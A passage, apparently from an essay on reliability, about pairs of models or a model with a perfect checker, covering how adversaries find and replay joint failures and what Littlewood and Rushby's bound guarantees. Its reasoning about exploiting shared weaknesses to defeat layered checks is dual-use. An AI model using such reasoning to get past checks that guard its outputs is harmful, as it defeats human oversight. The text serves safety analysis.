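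If a pair of models fails together on one ordinary demand in a million, a person who tries a million ordinary demands at random has a 63% chance of finding a joint failure. If the models always respond to the same input in the same way, a person who finds one can repeat it and make the pair fail every time. Someone who knows which subjects the models handle badly would need fewer tries. The pair might also fail on many strange inputs that no ordinary user would send, and a test on ordinary demands would not detect this.

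A second model can still make the search harder, because an input has to defeat both models. But the average failure rate does not measure how hard joint failures are to find. Shared weaknesses make them easier to find, because an input that defeats one model is then a good one to try on the other.

If someone can make channel A fail at will, p_A becomes 1 and Littlewood and Rushby's bound becomes p_B. In the payment example, there is at most a 1% chance that any payment over the limit can get through, however hard someone tries. The bound still holds because a perfect checker is correct on every possible demand, not just on average over common ones. Developers can rely on it only if their evidence for the checker covers every input that someone could send, including malformed ones.
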